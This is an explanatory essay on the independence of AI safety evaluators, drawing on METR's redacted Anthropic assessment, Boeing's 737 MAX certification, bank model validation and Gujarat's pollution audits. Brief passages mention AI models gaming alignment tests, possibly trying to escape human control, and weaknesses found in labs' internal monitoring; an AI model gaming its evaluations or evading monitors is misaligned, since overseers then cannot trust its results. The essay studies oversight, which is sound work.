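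METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% of it, though it considered this estimate very uncertain. On a simple reading, if Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR thought that other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Under Anthropic's own policy, described in the last section, it matters whether AI caused the acceleration as well as how large it was.

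METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent progress from accelerating further, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This may matter more than the current speed of progress, because it bears on how much time remains to make AI safe.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to the opening note of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

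According to METR, Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the evidence was confidential and could help competitors move faster. This is plausible, because a detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up research could serve as instructions for its competitors, and the resulting race would be the opposite of what Amodei wants. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell which purpose mattered more in any particular case.

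The redacted evidence might not have settled the question. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. This makes the redactions a more serious problem, because other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently. Without seeing it, they can't correct a judgement based on it the way they could correct a mistake in a published calculation.

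Anthropic also had broader rights over this assessment than under the terms it had announced in October. It could redact any non-public information, while the October terms limited redactions to a few narrow categories. The project began in August, which may explain the difference. It is unclear how much more METR could have published under the October terms, since some of the evidence might have fallen into a protected category anyway.

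### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on the same day that Anthropic announced the Accenture deal. More than 100 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several signatories work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and SecureBio, so they have both experience of the terms and a stake in them. The letter sets out five minimum conditions for a credible arrangement.

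The first is independence. A company should not own or govern its evaluators or do other significant business with them, and their pay should not depend on what they find. Evaluators should also disclose conflicts of interest and have full control over what they write. METR meets most of these requirements. It takes no cash from Anthropic for its work and discloses its social ties to AI companies, although it accepts free tokens. The October terms give it a good deal of editorial control, but Anthropic's power over the November text was too broad to meet the condition. Accenture fails because of its other business with Anthropic, even if its fee never depends on its findings.

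The signatories also want companies to use several evaluators with different expertise, and to let them report disagreements with each other and with staff. Anthropic does fairly well here. Besides METR and Accenture, it works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. METR has already publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

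The letter's standard for transparency is stricter than Anthropic's terms. Under the letter's standard, companies may ask for temporary redactions to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, and evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The terms that Сизов reports include neither a time limit on redactions nor direct access to the board. Anthropic's reason for the November redactions might well qualify as protecting intellectual property or public safety. A time limit would still make a big difference, because a research method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year. If progress really has doubled in speed, such secrets should go out of date sooner.

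Another condition is protection from retaliation, including hostile lawsuits and the loss of funding. Anthropic doesn't fund METR, so a harsh report would not bankrupt it, but METR could lose the access it needs to do this kind of work. Accenture has more to lose, since an angry client could cancel the evaluation contract and all its other business with the firm.

Finally, evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. Anthropic comes closest to meeting this condition. In 2025, METR managed only one interview to check the company's answers before publishing a review. For the November assessment, it held about fifteen. Fifteen candid interviews with randomly chosen staff would probably reveal a problem that one in five employees knew about, but if only one in a hundred knew, the interviews would miss it 86%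 of the time. To find a well-kept secret, METR would need to search documents and systems too.

The letter also recommends AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations, as one way to make such conditions routine. A shared standard would spare each evaluator from negotiating alone with a much richer company, and would make unusual concessions easier to notice. The AI Evaluator Forum lists METR, SecureBio and the research organisation Transluce as early adopters. But one of the Forum's examples is METR's pilot with four companies, in which a company could leave without anyone outside finding out. Adopting the standard evidently doesn't guarantee everything the signatories ask for, and they think far more work is needed.

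### The case against

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, however honest its staff are. One reason is METR's close social ties to AI companies, which the last section described.

Staffing is another problem. The November assessment took about 28 person-weeks and dealt mainly with one question. Amodei also wants embedded evaluators to report incidents, verify safety commitments and examine how the company trains its models. Six people can't do all of this thoroughly at a company with thousands of employees, so they will have to choose a few subjects and leave the rest to Anthropic.

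The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor works for a government, whereas Anthropic can take away any power METR has. If METR decided that a new model was too dangerous to release, it could publish that conclusion under the October terms, but Anthropic could release the model anyway and stop inviting METR in. More staff and better access would not change this. Gyges thinks that presenting such an arrangement as a real check looks suspiciously like an attempt to avoid oversight.

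It is also unclear how much the public gains from someone else's access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the objection in its title. A badge and a laptop give an evaluator the chance to look, but they don't show how well the evaluator looked or whether the conclusion is right. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a related point from Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, that expertise and tests that others can repeat matter as well as access. Outsiders can't repeat an analysis without the data.

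Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI is premature. She works at METR but was giving her own views, six weeks before the November assessment appeared. An auditor normally checks a company's claims against agreed standards, which Cotra argues don't exist for this risk. Companies don't make precise, verifiable claims, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on them. Cotra also thinks the field can't develop standards if it has to rely on judgements whose basis nobody else can see.

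Because of the November redactions, other researchers can mostly only decide how far to trust METR. If METR had published all its evidence, they could have argued about whether 80% was a sensible estimate of AI's share, and the next evaluator could have used a better method.

### What access adds

Still, the November assessment would have been very hard to do from outside. Public benchmark scores can show that a company's models are improving faster, but not whether the cause is AI, more researchers or more computing power. To estimate how much AI contributed, METR needed internal figures on all of these, and being able to ask the researchers helped.

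Access can also expose differences between what a company says publicly and what it believes, as it did with Anthropic's August risk report. In 2026, outside testers found new weaknesses in the internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI.

These are good reasons to let evaluators in even when they can't publish everything. A redacted report that discloses its redactions is more useful than no report, and the company's own staff and board may be able to read the full version. The risk is that every organisation holding a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. This risk justifies good security and keeping some material on the company's own laptops, but not keeping evaluators out.

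None of this gives METR the power to stop a release. Amodei answers that voluntary practices can become rules. He has long argued that when one company adopts a good practice, others follow, partly because they compete for the same staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he made embedded evaluators one of five elements of a proposed law on frontier AI. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace of development overall. He described Anthropic's voluntary steps as a start that the company hopes to formalise.

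Anthropic's request for a law weakens the suspicion that it is using METR to avoid oversight, since a company with that aim would be unlikely to ask for one. But the proposal isn't a law yet, and Anthropic could support embedded evaluators in general while lobbying for terms that suit it. Later arrangements tend to copy early ones, including their faults. If lawmakers copied the terms of the November assessment, every company could redact any non-public information it liked. The October terms would at least limit redactions to set categories and let evaluators object in public. To meet the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, lawmakers would also have to make redactions expire and stop companies from hiring evaluators that depend on those companies for other business.

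## Separate teams in one company: banks, Boeing and AI laboratories

Even if every AI company lets in embedded evaluators, its own employees will still do most of the checking. Those employees' pay, promotions and workload depend on executives who want the model released. Banks and aircraft makers have long relied on employees to check their colleagues' work, and investigators have examined one failure of that arrangement in detail.

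### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan, what their investments are worth and how much capital they need. In 2011, two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on catching errors in these models. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, the number of the letter that introduced it.

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) centers on *effective challenge*, which it defines as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They need the right incentives, enough competence and enough influence.

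To give validators the right incentives, a bank should generally choose people who neither built the model nor use it, and who have no stake in the verdict. It should also pay them according to the quality of their criticism. Validators need to know the relevant part of the business as well as the mathematics. They also need explicit authority to challenge developers and take their findings to more senior managers, and their boss needs enough standing to get problems fixed. If validators find serious faults, the bank should stop using the model or restrict it tightly until someone fixes them. If nobody can fix them, it should reject the model.

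Separate reporting lines can support independence, but the regulators wanted to judge it by its results. One sign that validators have influence is a record of models the bank changed because of their work. Developers could do some of the validation themselves, as long as an independent person reviewed their work and added further tests. A bank's internal auditors assess whether the whole system works, according to *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve's cover letter to the guidance.

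The regulators also warned banks not to rely on complaints from a model's users. A trader whose results look better because of a faulty model has little reason to report the fault.

Bank validators have an advantage over people who assess catastrophic risks from AI, because they can often compare a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a model estimates the daily loss that a trading desk should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, the desk should exceed it two or three times. If it does so ten times, the validator has strong evidence against the model, however senior its developer is. A year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that an AI company's risk estimate was right, so its evaluators have to rely more on persuasion.

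On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, including the need for reviewers with enough independence and standing to bring about change. But it drops the advice on validators' pay, and it ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review rather than to the bank's organisational structure. It also allows for a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validating it, with suitable controls. The 2011 version made a similar allowance for cases where validation wasn't feasible, for example because of a lack of data.

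Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so a bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications must work out its own controls. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about such systems.

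A company can easily put its checkers in a separate team and then ignore them, which is a good reason to care more about the quality of the review than about the organisation chart. But an examiner can see who a validator reports to much more easily than whether the validator held back a criticism.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design is safe, but it delegates much of the work to the manufacturers. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Under a system called *Organization Designation Authorization* (ODA), a company runs a unit of its own employees who make decisions on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, all paid and supervised by Boeing.

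The FAA used to appoint such engineers individually, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under ODA, Boeing appointed them, and its managers and advisers passed their questions on to the FAA. This saved the FAA's experts a lot of time. But an engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that the change removed an important check, because engineers under the old system knew they would lose their livelihoods if they didn't make decisions the way the FAA would.

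Boeing certified much of the 737 MAX in this way. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor. After faulty sensor readings triggered it, two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 24 engineers, or about one for every 60 members of Boeing's unit.

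The committee found four cases in which unit members knew something that the FAA should have heard:

- In 2013, a unit member approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing staff feared that calling it new would mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing's lawyer later pointed out that the team had kept the name MCAS, but the committee noted that this applied to internal use.
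- A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Several unit members knew of this test.
- In 2016, a unit member asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the question, found no real violation of a requirement and made minor adjustments.
- In 2017, a unit member knew that a warning about disagreement between sensors did not work on most of the fleet. It wasn't a safety-critical feature, but the certified design required it.

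In these cases, the unit members had the technical knowledge, and some of them noticed the danger. But no rule required them to report concerns to the FAA, and their colleagues could explain away a concern before it left the company. The FAA could refuse certification, but it couldn't act on a test it didn't know about.

### What the checkers said about pressure

In November 2016, during certification of the MAX, Boeing surveyed the members of its unit. More than 520 replied. Of these, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Four fifths of those who perceived such pressure had encountered it more than once. Respondents cited heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about their two roles.

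People who felt pressured may have been more likely to reply. But 39% of the 520 respondents is about 200 people. If the unit had 1,500 members at the time, that is about 13% of them, even if nobody else felt pressured. The survey measured perceived pressure, so it can't show how often pressure changed a decision.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure, and that competitive pressure never took priority over safety. Boeing's chief engineer added that the company trained managers in how to treat unit members, and that the FAA had audited the company's response. These answers don't address the 29%, who might have known how to report pressure but been afraid to do it. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible pressure on unit members,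 in June 2019 and March 2020.

Working for a different employer didn't fully protect checkers either. In an FAA survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in its aircraft certification service thought that external pressure, for example from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. One FAA employee complained that industry representatives went to increasingly senior managers until they got the answer they wanted. Across the wider safety organisation, 49% of respondents said they didn't report concerns because nobody would address them. Only a quarter of staff replied, so these figures may overstate the problem.

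### What the law changed

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Since 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new member of a manufacturer's design unit, and it can withdraw its approval at any time. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code allows a civil penalty for a supervisor at a maker of large passenger or cargo aircraft who interferes with a unit member's work for the FAA. Interference includes undue pressure and giving unit members work unrelated to certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* notes that the FAA must also appoint safety advisers who communicate with unit members throughout certification. This requirement partly restores the direct contact with the FAA that engineers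 had under the old system.

However, unit members must first report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and then reports to the FAA. This is efficient if the office is trustworthy, but members who fear retaliation from their employer must still go to the company first.

The Act also required an outside review of Boeing. A panel of 24 experts examined more than 4,000 pages of documents and seven surveys, held over 250 interviews, and reported in February 2024. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit, which reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and through *furlough ranking*, which affects who loses work first when the company makes cuts.

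Retaliation can therefore be hard to recognise. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reports that some employees told the panel they had not received an expected raise after mentioning safety concerns. CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* (2024) reports that managers treated some unit members differently and sometimes reassigned them. A manager could have a legitimate reason for any of these decisions, so an employee would struggle to prove retaliation. Aerospace Testing International notes that some of the managers who decide pay and discipline might also investigate safety reports. Boeing said that it strictly prohibits retaliation. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing, in its statement *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization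 Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### Evaluators at AI companies

No regulator delegates certification to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their evaluators work under rules the companies wrote themselves. The table compares frameworks the three companies published in 2025.

| Framework | Who reviews the evaluators' work | Who decides | Route to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Other internal teams and outside experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff can report breaches anonymously to the officer, or to board members if the report is about the officer |
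| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | A board committee oversees decisions, and the board can reverse them |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council | Those councils approve the response when a model nears a dangerous capability | None described |

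At all three companies, employees run most of the tests and more senior employees judge the results. Those senior employees can also have a leading role in building the models. In 2024, Anthropic appointed its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as Responsible Scaling Officer. He would have understood the evidence better than almost anyone, but a bank following SR 11-7 would not normally let a leader of model development approve the models.

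OpenAI's board committee appears to have more formal power. In 2024, the company announced that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. But a committee that hears mainly from executives may not learn that an evaluator disagreed with them, just as the FAA didn't learn about the simulator test.

Anthropic's reporting channel has a different gap. Its policy promised to protect people from retaliation if they reported breaches. But an evaluator might think the company was about to release a dangerous model even though it had fully followed its policy. The channel wouldn't clearly cover that concern, because there was no breach to report. Anthropic revised the policy in 2026, but any company that limits appeals to rule-breaking will have this problem.

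By early October 2026, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

Robinson's job makes his criticism worth taking seriously, but one resignation can't show how many of his colleagues agreed with him. OpenAI's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because a company can slow down for some releases and still put pressure on its evaluators. An anonymous survey like Boeing's would be more informative, especially if the company asked evaluators whether anyone had pressed them to change a finding and whether they would feel safe reporting such pressure. The company should commit to publishing the results before it knows what they are, since the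 public learned about Boeing's survey only because a whistleblower gave it to Congress.

### The case for keeping the teams close

Close teams find things that distant ones miss, as Anthropic's staff did with the faulty login exercises. They can also fix a bad exercise the same day, before the model has learned much from it.

Boeing's history also supports this argument. Its own employees discovered the slow pilot response and asked about repeated activation years before the crashes. The FAA's engineers were more independent, but an international review of the certification found that they may have lacked the technical insight to assess the aircraft because they had not been involved enough. To take all the checking away from Boeing's engineers, the FAA would have had to hire far more people with the same knowledge, and many of them would probably have come from Boeing.

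A company has good reason to let evaluators sit with developers, read their messages and suggest fixes, but that doesn't mean developers' managers should set the evaluators' pay or decide which findings to escalate. SR 11-7 sensibly drew this distinction by treating a model's developer as an important but not objective source of information.

### What protected the checkers

There is some evidence that a separate reporting line helps. The expert panel found that Boeing's reorganisation reduced the opportunities for interference but didn't fully protect unit members, because other managers still influenced their salaries and job security. At an AI company, the people who rank evaluators for raises and layoffs therefore shouldn't be responsible for shipping the model.

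Most of the evidence on budgets comes from cases where too few staff led to failures. The FAA's 24 engineers were legally independent, but they couldn't closely examine the work of 1,500 people. An AI company can similarly weaken its evaluators without overruling them, by giving them four days to test a model that needs four weeks. A fixed budget and a minimum testing period would make this harder.

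Power to stop a release helps only if the person who holds it hears about problems and is willing to act. Boeing's unit members could make decisions for the FAA, but according to ArcaMax, the panel found that both Boeing and the FAA had overruled some of them. Access to the board isn't enough either, because a warning can achieve little when nobody has to act on it. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX but not a member of the certification unit, asked Boeing in June 2018 to pause production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. He eventually took his concerns to the chief executive and the board, but Boeing didn't reduce production until after the second crash. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash.

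Protection from retaliation is the hardest of these features to verify. A ban on retaliation gives an employee a rule to cite, but it works poorly when the retaliation is a withheld raise. It would help if someone outside the evaluators' management reviewed the evaluators' pay, transfers and dismissals for a year or two after a serious disagreement.

Boeing's record also suggests sending evidence automatically to the board and an outside body when executives overrule an evaluator or a test result meets a severity threshold set in advance. Reporting then wouldn't depend on an evaluator's courage. Under such a rule, the FAA would have received the ten-second simulator result even if everyone at Boeing thought there was a good explanation for it.

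## Who pays the auditor: evidence from Gujarat and from bond ratings

Sending evidence automatically to an outside body helps only if the evidence was recorded honestly. An auditor who depends on a company for income may never write down a bad result. This problem is common because in most industries the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. In India, researchers tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor. Further evidence comes from a bond-rating agency that long ago changed how it earned its money.

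### Factories that chose their own auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required a yearly pollution audit from factories that could pollute heavily. Under the usual system, each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper, since an auditor that filed false readings could lose its certification and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

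*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all thought the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

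Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a reform at 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. A random 233 joined the new system and the other 240 stayed in the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

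### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for fine particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of this limit. That looks suspicious but doesn't prove fraud, because factories might have spent just enough on cleaning their smoke to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level they could easily meet. In either case, a second measurement should also come out just under the limit.

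Near the end of the second year, the colleges measured again at a sample of factories in both systems. The table gives the share of particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Second measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, 59% of the second measurements were above the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. Some factories were also much cleaner than their auditors had reported. Those auditors probably wrote down a number just under the limit because it was cheaper than measuring, even though an honest reading would have pleased the client more.

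Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5% in the new system. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more violations at the factories in the new one, so the reform changed how auditors behaved and didn't just attract more honest ones.

Factories knew when their auditor was coming and may have run their pollution-control equipment harder that day, which could explain part of the gap between the audits and the surprise visits. But factories in both systems had the same notice, so notice can't easily explain why the gap was so much smaller under the new system.

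About six months after the last audits, pollution at factories in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator enforced those limits. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few very dirty factories strongly influenced it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

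The regulator approved the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and factories pay a fixed price. India's national rules of 2025 also call for random assignment, as Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country still needs pooled fees, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly.

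### When bond issuers began to pay

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and a borrower with a better rating can pay less interest. Until July 1974, investors paid for Standard and Poor's (S&P) ratings. S&P then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. They used Moody's as the benchmark because a change in the economy should affect both agencies' ratings. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P switched to charging issuers, and the difference disappeared afterwards.

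The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, according to the researchers' 2011 summary of the study, as if S&P had moved one bond in five up a full category. This lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year at the time. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

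*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* offers another explanation for the increase. A company that pays for its rating may share more private information with the agency, so a higher rating could also be a better-informed one. The study finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors, so some of the increase may have been deserved. Private information could matter most for weak borrowers, which would explain why their ratings rose, but it is harder to see why it would matter most for bonds that brought in higher fees.

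Returning to a system in which investors pay for ratings would not remove the conflict of interest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that these ratings can also be biased towards what the paying investors want. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors to scrutinise the rating.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

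Many AI evaluators depend on the companies they check, as Gujarat's auditors did. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations internally. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received funding from developers they helped to evaluate.

In Gujarat, an engineering college could check an auditor's reading by sampling the same chimney with the same equipment a few days later. A second team can likewise rerun a fixed test on an AI model, but the biggest difference from Gujarat is that it can't measure whether the risk of a catastrophe is "low". As Cotra argued, auditors of this risk have no agreed standards to apply, so no third party could settle METR's dispute with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold by measuring again. Without an agreed answer, a funder can't pay evaluators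 for accuracy or easily tell a lenient evaluator from one who honestly sees less danger.

One partial substitute is to test the evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) suggests mixing simulated cases into evaluators' routine work without telling them which are simulated. These cases could be a mix of harmless models and ones with planted faults, like those in the blind audits, and would catch carelessness and some dishonesty. The paper also opposes paying evaluators more for finding more failures.

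Gujarat introduced its reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much the source of the money mattered. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, they could pick a lenient one even if the fee was fixed and came from a central pool. If nobody checked the readings, a well-paid auditor could keep the extra money and do no extra work. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay, since the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped when accuracy pay began. But the new system also paid nearly twice the usual price. An AI company that paid its auditors through a neutral fund and changed nothing else would be trying something the experiment didn't test.

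The bond study comes closer to isolating the effect of payment, although the switch may also have given S&P better information. An AI developer might likewise share more with an evaluator it has hired. But payment isn't necessary for access, since METR has seen Anthropic's private documents under agreements that involved no fee.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year of the experiment, and they offered to do more audits than the new system needed. If only two organisations could properly test a model for biological risks, a developer and both evaluators would know that they would probably work together again. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditors in other industries often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees.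 An evaluator whose only clients were five frontier developers, each paying the same amount, would get 20% of its income from each. It would need at least seven such clients to stay below 15%.

Frequent random changes could also be wasteful, because each new evaluator needs time to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial audits. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an independent committee choose among qualified evaluators by rotation or competitive bidding. The developer could object only if an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification. When there are few evaluators, this is more practical than a lottery, and it still stops developers from choosing a lenient one.

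### Ways to fund AI evaluators

The simplest option is for evaluators to take no payment from developers, as METR does, but someone still has to pay their staff. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that funding for evaluations comes largely from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Donors have preferences too, as the investors who paid for ratings did. A foundation that supports evaluations because it fears a catastrophe may prefer an alarming result to a reassuring one. And an evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still lose its access if it displeases the developer.

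Developers could instead pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the evaluators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or an estimated $10 million to $50 million for a top company. Even $50 million is only a quarter of what Anthropic expects to invest each year in its arrangement with Accenture. The paper proposes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, start the fund with money from its founding members.

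A voluntary fund leaves companies free to stop contributing. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to add more. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that makes companies pay in advance. A separate administrator would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found, and neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the administrator.

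Their main precedents support only part of this plan. American listed companies must fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but they still hire their own auditors. Drug companies' fees help pay for reviews by a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration. In every market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its auditor directly. They raised the money for the central pool in their experiment themselves, so they didn't test whether an industry would keep such a fund going.

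Government funding would make evaluators less dependent on developers but more dependent on politicians. Kalkar and colleagues warn of political shifts, budget restrictions and salary caps. Salary caps would make it much harder to hire experts whom AI companies also want. Governments can also share the cost with industry. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution and has separate committees to review the research. Britain's financial regulator can order an expert review of a firm and make the firm pay for it.

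AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a danger would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to pay for honest assessments. This should work best for accidents that an insurer could afford to cover. If a disaster would bankrupt the insurer, the insurer has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster could be.

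From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to be audited every year by outside auditors who are "financially independent" of them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the law doesn't specify who decides which auditors qualify. If developers can choose their own auditors, those auditors will have a reason to be lenient even if their fees never depend on what they find.

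## What happens after an outsider reports a danger

Even an honest and well-paid evaluator makes a model safer only if somebody acts on the findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, Belfer Center, 2026) examines how often that happens. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contain 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, and the paper traces how companies and governments responded to the worrying ones.

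### Most warnings have no public answer

The researchers first selected adverse findings that rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. This left 211 findings. A company can't easily call a danger trivial after promising to guard against it, so using the companies' frameworks makes the results harder to dismiss. But it may exclude harms that the frameworks don't mention.

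The researchers had set criteria in advance for what counted as a significant risk, and 179 findings met them. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), they found no such response. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

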